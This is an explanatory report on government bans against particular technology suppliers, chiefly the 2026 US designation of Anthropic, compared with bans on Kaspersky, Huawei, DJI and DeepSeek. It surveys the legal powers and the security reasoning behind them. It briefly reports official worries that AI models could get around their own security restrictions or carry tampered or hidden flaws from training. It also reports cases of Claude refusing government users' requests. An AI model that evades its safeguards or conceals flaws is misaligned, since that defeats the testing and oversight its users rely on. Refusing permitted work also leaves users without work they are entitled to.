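# Government bans on particular AI developers and their consequences

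## What a ban on a developer is, and the main cases

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. Just over an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a security risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) had demanded the right to use it in all lawful cases. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

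Trump's order was a vendor ban, which is a government order that forbids some group of users to buy or use a named company's products. Governments have issued such bans for about a decade, mostly against Russian and Chinese makers of software, telecoms equipment and drones. The usual ground is supply chain risk, the risk that someone will use a supplier's product to sabotage, spy on or disrupt a government system. In US procurement law, a formal finding of this risk is called a designation, and it allows an agency to exclude the company. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the United States had never before publicly applied this designation to an American company.

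### What a vendor ban is not

A ban on a developer takes away its chance to bid for government work. A company whose contract lapses, or that loses to a competitor, can still bid for the next contract. Judge Rita Lin relied on this difference when she ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, but that Anthropic had lost the right to compete for any federal work. Inside an agency, a ban can look like an ordinary decision to drop a product, since the agency stops using the product in both cases. Eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, argued that dropping Claude had been only "internal IT housekeeping". Lin disagreed, because agency after agency had announced at the time that it was carrying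 out the president's order. She found that five others, including NASA, had taken steps in the same direction but had made no final decision.

Debarment is the usual way to exclude a contractor that has committed fraud or seriously broken its contracts. It normally starts with an accusation about past conduct, the company can respond before the decision becomes final, and the exclusion generally lasts no more than three years. A vendor ban is based on a prediction of what a supplier might do, or what a foreign government might make it do, and it often has no end date. It can also have weaker safeguards. Lin noted that the statute behind one of the Anthropic designations omits the standard debarment procedures, presumably because Congress had foreign adversaries in mind, who mostly have no due process rights. The result may feel much the same to the company, and Lin herself described Anthropic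 as "permanently debarred".

A ban on one developer is harder to distinguish from a general rule. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The rule applied to all developers, who could accept it or forgo the contracts. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted lawful use without further limits. If the Pentagon had only declined to buy from Anthropic for failing to meet the same condition, it would not have been banning a vendor. The government relies on this reasoning to defend its actions, and the D.C. Circuit accepted it for one of the two designations. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions. Lin, considering the broader set of measures and a different statute, concluded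 that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

Finally, an export control restricts who may receive a product, usually to keep a powerful product from people who might misuse it. Anthropic has been subject to an export control as well as a ban, so the two are easy to confuse. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), the administration said it was concerned that the models could get around their own security restrictions. It lifted the order a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with the company. The order was not based on doubts about whether US agencies could trust Anthropic as a supplier.

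### How far a ban reaches

Bans differ most in whom they bind. The narrowest apply only to the phones and computers that a government issues to its staff. Wider bans cover whole agencies, including their servers, their cloud services and any system that contains the product. Some extend to contractors, and wider ones to the operators of critical infrastructure such as telephone networks. The widest cover everybody in the country. The wider a ban is, the more it binds people who have not seen the government's evidence and who may face quite different risks from those of a defence ministry.

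DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose chatbot became famous in January 2025, has mostly faced the narrower kinds of ban. Within weeks, Australia and Taiwan barred its products from government use, and Texas barred them from state devices. Italy's data protection authority went much further and ordered the company to stop handling the data of people in Italy.

A ban can spread beyond government, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. In 2017 the US government told civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, and in 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited its sale to anyone in the United States.

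Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, is the main case of an infrastructure ban. In 2020, Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A 2018 US law had already barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that use it.

A US law of December 2023 stopped federal agencies from buying drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, or by other Chinese companies. Two years later the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models for sale, including DJI's, but let owners keep flying the drones they had.

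The Anthropic measures fall at different points in the middle of the scale, and none applied to the general public. Trump's post covered every federal agency. The designation letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower and excluded the company only from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. Hegseth's post was the widest. It forbade military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic", so a firm selling boots to the army could not have used Claude to answer its other customers' emails.

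Contractors had to work out which version applied. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the administration's direction and look to other providers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defence (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Anthropic had told customers on the first evening that the law could apply only to their work on Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department later took a similarly narrow view in court, stating that contractors could go on using Claude for other work (Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

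Meanwhile, the announcement had effects that the designation, on that reading, did not require. This suggests that a ban's legal scope is a poor guide to its practical effects, at least in the first weeks. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

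The courts have since narrowed the measures. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the bar on contractors' other dealings. Only the exclusion from military contracts survives, which the D.C. Circuit upheld by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

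### How an AI model reaches its users

Unlike a drone or a radio mast, an AI model of the kind DeepSeek and Anthropic make is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a fairly short program that uses them. This difference affects what a ban can achieve. The developer's computers set the weights by adjusting them little by little, over enormous amounts of text, until the model becomes good at predicting what comes next. Further training then shapes how it answers. When a user types a request, known as a prompt, the program runs it through the weights to produce an answer. With access to tools such as a web browser, the same model can also carry out tasks with little supervision. Engineers cannot tell from the weights everything a model will do, so they find out largely by testing it.

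The weights are a file, and for security purposes a great deal depends on whose computers hold it.

Most people use a model on the developer's own servers, through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software send prompts. The developer therefore receives every prompt and can store, screen or block it. It can also replace the model overnight or cut the customer off. An official who pastes a confidential draft into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company that keeps its data in China. Commercial Claude has safeguards that check for harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

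A customer can also get a model through a cloud company, which keeps a copy of the weights in its own data centres and rents out access to the model. How much the developer can still see or change depends on the arrangement, and in the Pentagon's case it was very little. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to evidence the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each model before they approve it, and the model does not change afterwards. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which also goes through testing. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

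This evidence badly weakened the Pentagon's original argument that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but some concerns remained. Training happens before delivery, so any tendencies it creates stay in the model wherever it is hosted. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government also argued that Anthropic could tamper with a future version before delivering it. Testing is the obvious defence against that, but how reliable it is remains a technical question that the choice of cloud provider does not settle.

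Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run such an open-weight model, and other companies can host it for their own customers. The developer does not see the prompts and cannot update or withdraw the copies. DeepSeek releases its models this way, so if a ministry blocks DeepSeek's app because data might flow to China, the block does not affect a copy of a DeepSeek model in a domestic data centre. Data sent to that copy need not go to China, but the copy still has any bias or hidden flaw from training.

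An order that names only the company treats these situations alike. That may be deliberate, since a simple rule is easier to enforce. But the same ban can remove a serious exposure for one user and almost none for another.

### What governments hope to gain, and what else may follow

The most direct benefit of a ban is protection from a hostile supplier. Congress passed the 2018 law, which the D.C. Circuit applied, to let agencies keep out technology that someone might use to extract data or disrupt a system. If a foreign government can give a supplier orders, removing the product is more reliable than trying to catch each misuse. A central decision also saves dozens of agencies from each making the same assessment, which some don't have the staff to do well.

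In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon instead wanted assurance that a tool would work when soldiers depended on it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might stop unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The Pentagon framed the issue as one of authority, saying that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic answered that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions.

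Benefits like these are hard to measure because they consist of harms that didn't happen, such as sabotage or a refusal at the wrong moment, while cancelled contracts are easy to count. A fair assessment has to allow for this difference without accepting every benefit a government claims.

A ban also does harm beyond the banned company's lost sales. It can weaken cyber defence by removing a useful tool along with a risk. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models are strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, and within two months of Trump's order the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy Mythos. Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really fear the company, and it is also evidence that the government found the product hard to do without.

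A ban also affects a developer's reasons for accepting or refusing government demands. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, announced a deal for classified military work within hours of the February orders. O'Brien and Toropin report that it had sought similar protections and later had to amend its agreements. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Such companies might decide it is safest to accept the government's terms, or they might avoid government work. It is not obvious which response will be more common.

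Bans also matter for competition between countries. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the Anthropic designation "a gift to our adversaries" and a misuse of a power meant for technology that adversaries control. By the Pentagon's reasoning, adversaries gain more from an American military that must ask a company's permission to use its own tools than from the designation.

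## The legal powers used and how far each reaches

After the February orders against Anthropic, lawyers were unsure which law the government was relying on. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, from the law firm Venable, suggested two candidates: section 3252 of the military procurement code (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It found no clear precedent under either for a ban on contractors' unrelated business. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's central purchasing, removed Anthropic from its main supplier schedule on the evening of the orders.

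Congress has given the US government several narrow powers to ban companies, but no general one. Each power has its own decision-maker and test, so a company can defeat a ban under one law and stay banned under another, as Anthropic has so far.

### Orders to stop using a product

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acted against Kaspersky on 13 September 2017 with a binding operational directive, a compulsory instruction to federal agencies on computer security. DHS needs only a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk to issue one, according to the Federal Register (2017) notice. The directive, *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. Kaspersky had until 3 November to object, and DHS made its decision final in December.

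The directive had large gaps. It did not apply to national security systems or to certain systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, where an agency is least likely to notice it.

Congress went further that December with section 1634 of the annual defence act. From 1 October 2018, no part of the federal government could use anything Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". Because Congress made the decision itself, it did not have to publish findings or hear the company first.

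That left Kaspersky to argue that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the main test is whether the burden on the company is so far out of proportion to the law's stated protective purpose that the purpose looks like a pretext. A poor fit between the two is not enough to make a law unconstitutional. Kaspersky lost on that test. Its separate suit against the directive also failed, because the wider statutory ban would have stayed in force whatever happened to the directive.

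Procurement officials then extended section 1634 to contractors. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2018), a rule published in the Federal Register, bars contractors from supplying Kaspersky products to the government or using them to develop anything first produced under a government contract. Contractors must report any Kaspersky products they discover and pass the same duties on to their subcontractors. The rule covers even tiny purchases and off-the-shelf software, but contractors can still keep Kaspersky on computers that play no part in their government work. Officials estimated that 5 percent of contractors would have something to report.

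Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, the main US law against Huawei, removes that freedom. Part A bars agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and some equipment from three Chinese makers of cameras and radios. Part B bars agencies from contracting with any company that *uses* such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unconnected with the contract. The defence secretary can add other suppliers that the secretary reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government. Congress did not have to give Huawei a hearing before naming it, and in February 2020 a federal court in Texas rejected Huawei's claim that the law was a bill of attainder.

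### Orders that close the market

None of these measures applied to private customers unless they also worked for the government. The Commerce Department has been able to reach private customers since 2019, when Executive Order 13873 gave it power over foreign information technology. To use this power, it must find that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier, and that the supplier's dealings pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security or to Americans' safety. The department's regulations list the adversaries, which include Russia. The power does not cover an American company without such a tie, so the government could not have used it on Anthropic.

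The procedure is slow and gives the company several chances to argue its case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) records that the Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce sent a subpoena in May 2022, met the company twice that year, and served a preliminary decision in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in writing in January 2024 and proposed safeguards instead of a ban. Commerce rejected them as inadequate and issued the ban in June.

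The Commerce Department's 2024 order forbids Kaspersky and its affiliates to provide antivirus or other security software, directly or indirectly, in the United States or to any US person, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The ban applies to the seller, so people who already had the software broke no law by keeping it. But updates stopped at the end of September 2024, and without them the software cannot recognise new malware and soon loses most of its value.

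The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can keep devices that emit radio signals off the US market, since most of them need its approval before anyone may import or sell them. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, it keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It must list a product once Congress, the Commerce Department, a national security agency or a qualified interagency body has found that the product poses such a risk, and it does not assess the risk itself. Telecoms companies may not spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and the FCC no longer approves new models of it. The act does not require a hearing before a product is listed, but a company can challenge the listing in a federal appeals court.

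The defence act of December 2024 applied an unusual version of this procedure to DJI. It gave national security agencies one year to decide whether the company's equipment posed an unacceptable risk, and required the FCC to list DJI if none of them decided. The government could therefore keep new DJI products off the market by letting the deadline pass, which would leave DJI with no finding to contest.

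Just before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House delivered a much broader finding, that drones and critical drone parts made in any foreign country posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC listed them on 22 December 2025, together with the DJI equipment described in the 2024 act. Shops could still sell models that the FCC had already approved. In January 2026 the FCC granted two exemptions until the start of 2027, one for drones on a list vetted for the Pentagon and one for drones with enough American content, but neither helped DJI.

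### The Pentagon's lists and designations

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company qualifies if it belongs to or works with the Chinese military, or contributes to China's programme of sharing technology between civilian and military industry. Listing at first mainly hurt a company's reputation, but under a later law the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy their products through others, with an exception for components. The Pentagon does not have to consult a company before listing it. DJI, which has been on the list since 2022, challenged its listing in a federal district court and lost in September 2025.

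Section 3252 can be used against suppliers with no link to China. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, lets the defence secretary and the secretaries of the army, navy and air force exclude a supplier. After consulting procurement officials, the secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress receives a summary of the reasons, but the section gives the supplier no right to be notified or to reply. If the secretary also decides that the reasons are too sensitive to disclose, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion in a bid protest, the usual way to contest a contract decision.

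Congress made this power easier to use in December 2024, fourteen months before Hegseth used it in the Anthropic dispute. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* shows that the secretary previously needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Congress dropped that requirement, along with a limit on how far down the hierarchy the secretary could delegate the decision.

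The main limit on section 3252 is that it covers only national security systems, meaning those that handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command. Companies that bid for such work get a general warning in a standard clause, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), that the government may rely on secret intelligence about them and their suppliers.

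FASCSA covers much more. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* lets the head of any executive agency exclude a supplier of almost any information technology, including cloud services and devices with computers inside them. The safeguards are also stronger. The agency's acquisition and information chiefs must jointly recommend the exclusion, after which the supplier has 30 days to respond. The agency head must make the same findings of necessity as under section 3252 and review the decision every year. Foreign ownership alone is not enough to justify exclusion. But in urgent cases the agency head may exclude the supplier first and hear its objections afterwards, as Hegseth did with Anthropic.

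Only the D.C. Circuit can review such an exclusion, and the company must file within 60 days. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* lets the court overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, not authorized by the statute or not supported by substantial evidence. The government shows classified evidence only to the judges, so a company can lose without learning the strongest evidence against it.

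FASCSA also allows orders that cover several agencies at once, on the recommendation of an interagency council. McCarter & English (2024), a law firm, advised contractors that they must look up these orders in the government's procurement database and may have to audit their own systems. Contractors must disclose any banned item they find and try to keep it out of the contract.

The two statutes define supply chain risk in similar words, with a few differences that turned out to matter:

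| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
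| What is at risk | National security systems | Information technology and the data on it |

Section 3252 does not define "adversary". FASCSA's "any person" plainly includes Americans, but it is less clear whether that person must intend harm. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that intent is required, but "manipulate" can be read either way. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit's majority held that FASCSA requires no ill intent, and Judge Henderson dissented on that point. CCIA, a trade association, describes this split in its critical account of the ruling, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

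### Two European powers

Italy acted against DeepSeek under the EU's data protection law, which applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU. On 28 January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority did not have to show any threat to national security. The order binds DeepSeek but not its users, and DeepSeek could appeal to an Italian court.

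The EU has so far relied on its member states to restrict suppliers to telecoms networks. Its 2020 "toolbox" of 5G security measures recommends that governments restrict high-risk suppliers, and the European Commission stated in 2023 that Huawei and ZTE were high-risk. Only some governments have imposed bans. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would make restrictions compulsory and give mobile operators 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers from key parts of their networks. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt the proposal before it becomes law.

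### What one firm would have to remove

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Who is bound | Is the company heard first? | Where it can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS directive | Homeland Security secretary | Reasonably suspected risk | Most federal agencies | Yes, before the decision is final | District court |
| Section 1634 | Congress | Nothing | All federal bodies, and contractors in their government work | No | District court, on constitutional grounds |
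| Commerce power | Commerce secretary | Tie to a foreign adversary, and undue or unacceptable risk | The seller, across the US market | Yes | Federal courts |
| Section 889 | Congress; defence secretary may add names | Nothing for the named companies | Agencies, and contractors in all their business | No | District court |
| FCC Covered List | Congress or security officials; the FCC then lists | Unacceptable risk | Sellers of new models, and subsidised telecoms firms | Not required | Appeals court |
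| Section 1260H | Defence secretary | Chinese military link | The Pentagon | Not required | District court |
| Section 3252 | Defence secretary or a service secretary | Necessity, with no milder measure available | Suppliers to national security systems | Not required | District court, with limits if the reasons are secret |
| FASCSA (one agency) | Agency head | Necessity, with no milder measure available | The agency and its contractors | Yes, or afterwards if urgent | D.C. Circuit only |
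| Italian data order | Data protection authority | Breach of data law | DeepSeek | Briefly | Italian courts |
| EU 5G toolbox | National governments | Varies | Telecoms operators | Varies | National courts |

Suppose a firm sells one version of its scheduling software to the Pentagon and another to private hospitals. Both include an assistant built on Claude. The firm has Kaspersky antivirus on its laptops and a Huawei router in the office that serves the hospitals.

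The DHS directive probably requires nothing of this firm, because it binds agencies and exempts many Pentagon systems. Section 1634 is stricter. Under it, the firm must keep Kaspersky out of the Pentagon version and, on a cautious reading, off the laptops of staff who write that version. Staff who work only for the hospitals could keep it. The Commerce ban doesn't require the firm to delete the antivirus, but the firm can no longer buy or update it, or build it into what it sells to the hospitals.

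The firm must remove the router, even if no Pentagon data passes through it, because Section 889 applies to a contractor's whole business and a router is normally an essential part of an office network. The hospitals can keep any Huawei equipment of their own. Under the FCC list, the firm could keep an approved router but could not replace it with a new Huawei model. The list of Chinese military companies affects only what the Pentagon buys. Neither European measure would require anything of a firm that is not a telecoms operator.

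Claude is the harder case. Judge Lin ruled against the section 3252 designation in August. Even if the designation were in force, it would apply only if the Pentagon version were part of a national security system, and software that books clinic appointments probably is not. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department had also told her court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software, even for such a system.

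The FASCSA exclusion, which the D.C. Circuit upheld, applies to the department or its contractors integrating Claude into the Pentagon's information systems. If it covers this contract, the firm must remove Claude from the Pentagon version but can leave it in the hospitals' version. It is less certain whether the firm's programmers may still use Claude to write the Pentagon version, because the Justice Department's assurance was about section 3252. A careful firm would ask the Pentagon before doing so.

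Under Hegseth's February post, the firm would also have had to stop buying Claude for the hospitals. Section 889 is the only US power in the table that similarly restricts what a contractor may use in its private business, and Congress limited it to equipment and services from Chinese suppliers.

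## What makes a foreign supplier a security risk

Congress aimed Section 889 at Chinese suppliers because it feared that China's government could turn them against their American customers. A similar fear lies behind the bans on Kaspersky and DJI. Officials seldom set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly like this:

- The supplier's product has deep access to its users' systems or data.
- A foreign state can compel the supplier to misuse that access.
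- That state is hostile.
- Users would not detect the misuse in time to prevent serious harm.
- So a government may exclude the supplier without proof that it has done anything wrong.

The argument that a foreign supplier is a security risk combines three grounds that people often conflate. Capability is what someone could do through the product. Compulsion is a state's power to make the company cooperate. Intent is the state's or the company's wish to do harm. Evidence for one is little evidence for the others. For example, an engineer can establish capability by taking a router apart, but can't learn the Chinese government's intent that way.

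### Where the argument can fail

Antivirus software has deep access to a computer. It opens files to check them for malware and takes frequent updates from its maker. Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS official, told Congress in 2017 that an attacker could exploit these "elevated privileges" to damage the systems the software is meant to protect. Tatel compared such an attacker to a thief who has stolen a security guard's master key. But American antivirus makers have the same access, so access alone cannot justify excluding a foreign one. Some of a supplier's products also don't need this access. Kaspersky argued that Congress could have banned its software but not its services, some of which, such as written briefings on hacking groups, give the company no way into a customer's computer.

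The debate about whether governments can compel suppliers to help with intelligence work has mostly concerned China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law", as quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. The article applies to DeepSeek as much as to Huawei. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies can request help from companies and citizens, and under Article 16 their officers may enter restricted premises, question people and collect files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. An analysis on the website Lawfare found signs of a shift from "defense" to "offense", with new duties to help China gather intelligence.

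Lawyers disagree about whether a Chinese company could refuse to help with espionage. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, thought Huawei could not, according to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* The article also gave the counter-argument that Chinese law protects companies' "legitimate interests", and that in theory an intelligence officer cannot make a company act against them. In practice, it added, the authorities routinely ask technology companies for data.

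Huawei promoted a legal opinion in its favour. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* objected that the opinion came from a member of the Chinese Communist Party, and that the law firm Clifford Chance, which reviewed it, had said it was not giving an opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also thought that the 2017 law only wrote down what the security services already did. If so, the wording of Article 7 hardly matters. The risk then depends on whether a company could take the security services to an independent court and win, which it has little prospect of doing in China.

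Other states have similar powers. Britain's Telecommunications Act of 1984 let a minister direct phone companies on national security grounds, and US law can force American companies to hand over foreigners' messages. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese law may also compel Chinese staff of American companies to assist with investigations, so an American supplier with engineers in Shenzhen faces some of the same pressure as a Chinese one. A power to compel therefore does not distinguish a dangerous supplier from a safe one unless the state that holds it is hostile, and even then the difference is one of degree.

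Few people in Washington doubted Russia's hostility in 2017, months after it had interfered in a US presidential election. It is harder to judge whether a hostile state would use a particular company. Kaspersky operated in 200 countries and territories, and the discovery that Russia had used it for spying or sabotage could have ruined the company, which is a lot to risk for one operation. A government might still take that risk in a war, or keep the access in reserve for one. It can also break in through suppliers from other countries. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had planted malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a software company in Texas. The US government later attributed the operation to Russian intelligence, and a ban on Russian suppliers would not have prevented it.

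To detect wrongdoing, users can test a product, watch its network traffic and sometimes read its source code, and a company that expects such checks has a reason to behave. These checks work best on products that seldom change. They work much better on a drone that never connects to the internet than on antivirus software. Antivirus software routinely uploads suspicious files, so the theft of a document can look like normal analysis, and an update can change the software's behaviour overnight.

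Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the risk outweighs the cost of removing the product. That comparison is sensitive to the estimates used, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the state will try to use the product in a given year, a 50 percent chance that it can get hold of the company's access, and a 10 percent chance that nobody will notice in time. Multiplied together, these give a 1 percent chance of serious harm each year. If the harm would cost $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year, so a ban costing $20 million a year is worthwhile. If the attacker would have got in by another route half the time, the ban saves only $25 million a year. If instead only 2 percent of attempts would go unnoticed, the expected loss falls to $10 million a year and the ban costs more than it saves.

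None of these numbers depends on past wrongdoing, so the argument can succeed against a supplier that has done nothing wrong. This also makes it dangerous, because outsiders cannot check most of the inputs, and a government can justify excluding almost any supplier by multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm.

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky fits the argument better than Huawei or DJI. Manfra gave Congress three reasons for the DHS directive: antivirus software has broad access, some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept data crossing Russian networks. Because interception needs no cooperation, Kaspersky could have put its customers at risk even if it had refused every order. Sean Kanuck, an expert witness, told a House subcommittee that Russia could reach federal computers through Kaspersky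 without any "willful complicity" by the company.

There was less public evidence of intent. Members of Congress cited reports that the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had studied at a KGB cryptography institute and worked for Russian intelligence before starting the company. Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. Their answers indicated what insiders believed but gave the public no reasoning to examine.

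The most damaging allegation appeared in October 2017, a few weeks after the directive. The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen secret files from the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor, apparently after spotting them through the Kaspersky antivirus installed there. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy but conceded part of the story. It said that in 2014 its software had flagged an archive on an American home computer as malware and copied it to the company for analysis. An analyst found that it contained the source code of hacking tools and some documents with classification markings, and Eugene Kaspersky had the archive deleted. The company said that it had shared the files with nobody, and that somebody else could have taken them through a backdoor in pirated software the computer's owner had installed.

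The two accounts largely agree on what Kaspersky's software could do. It could find secret American files and send them to the company, and the company says the software did this while working as designed. The accounts differ on who else got the files and whether anyone at Kaspersky meant that to happen. No public evidence has settled this.

The courts did not settle the question either. Kaspersky Lab (2018) wrote in its complaint that no court had ever made an adverse finding against it, and that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that it had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. Because the government had asked for the case to be dismissed at the outset, the D.C. Circuit had to accept the company's factual allegations as true. Tatel used the congressional hearings only as evidence of what Congress had heard, not as evidence that it was correct, and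 did not discuss the contractor's files. The court did not rely on any secret intelligence the government may have had.

Kaspersky lost its bill-of-attainder claim because the court found that Congress had a genuine protective purpose. Judge Tatel found a "not insignificant probability" that Kaspersky's products could have compromised federal systems, and weighed it against the size of the harm. Congress did not have to wait for the damage, and he concluded that the ban was "prophylactic, not punitive". He added that the protective purpose was clear enough to satisfy even the stricter of the tests the court had used in earlier cases. The court did not find that the evidence of spying was strong.

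Kaspersky had proposed milder measures, including a ban with an expiry date and permission to keep selling if it left Russia. It also asked why Congress had singled it out when many other security companies operated there. Tatel answered that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first, and that the experts had warned about Kaspersky but not the others. He thought ordinary debarment would have been worse for everyone, since Kaspersky would still have lost future contracts while its software stayed on federal computers.

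He also stressed that everyone else remained free to buy the company's products, which stopped being true with the Commerce Department's ban in 2024. The court's reasoning therefore supports the later ban less well than the earlier one, when the government was acting as a customer rather than as a regulator restricting what others could buy.

### Huawei

The House Intelligence Committee investigated Huawei and ZTE for eleven months and in October 2012 urged American companies not to use their equipment. The committee reasoned that Chinese law would oblige both companies to cooperate if the government asked to use their systems for malicious purposes. China's National Intelligence Law came nearly five years later, so the argument that Chinese companies can be compelled to help their government never depended only on that law. The committee also complained that Huawei had not properly answered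 its questions, especially those about its ties to the Chinese state and the Communist Party.

The committee did not conclude in public that either company had breached national security, and put some of its evidence in a classified annex. Huawei replied that the committee had failed to provide "clear information or evidence" for its concerns, according to Out-Law's *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*. That was a fair description of the public report. But the committee thought the companies should have to prove that they were free of state influence, and had not set out to prove espionage itself. Perhaps no large Chinese company could have met that burden of proof.

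Huawei has also said that no government has ever asked it to do intelligence work. The Strategist pointed out that this doesn't address Australia's reason for excluding the company, which was what China could require of it later. A drawback of this reasoning is that Huawei has little to gain from good behaviour, because even a perfect record could not rule out a future order or remove the suspicion.

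In February 2020 the US national security adviser told The Wall Street Journal that the government had evidence that Huawei could secretly access sensitive information in networks it had built. The adviser did not claim that Huawei had used this access to spy for China. Huawei denied having such access. The government had shown its intelligence to some allies but did not publish it.

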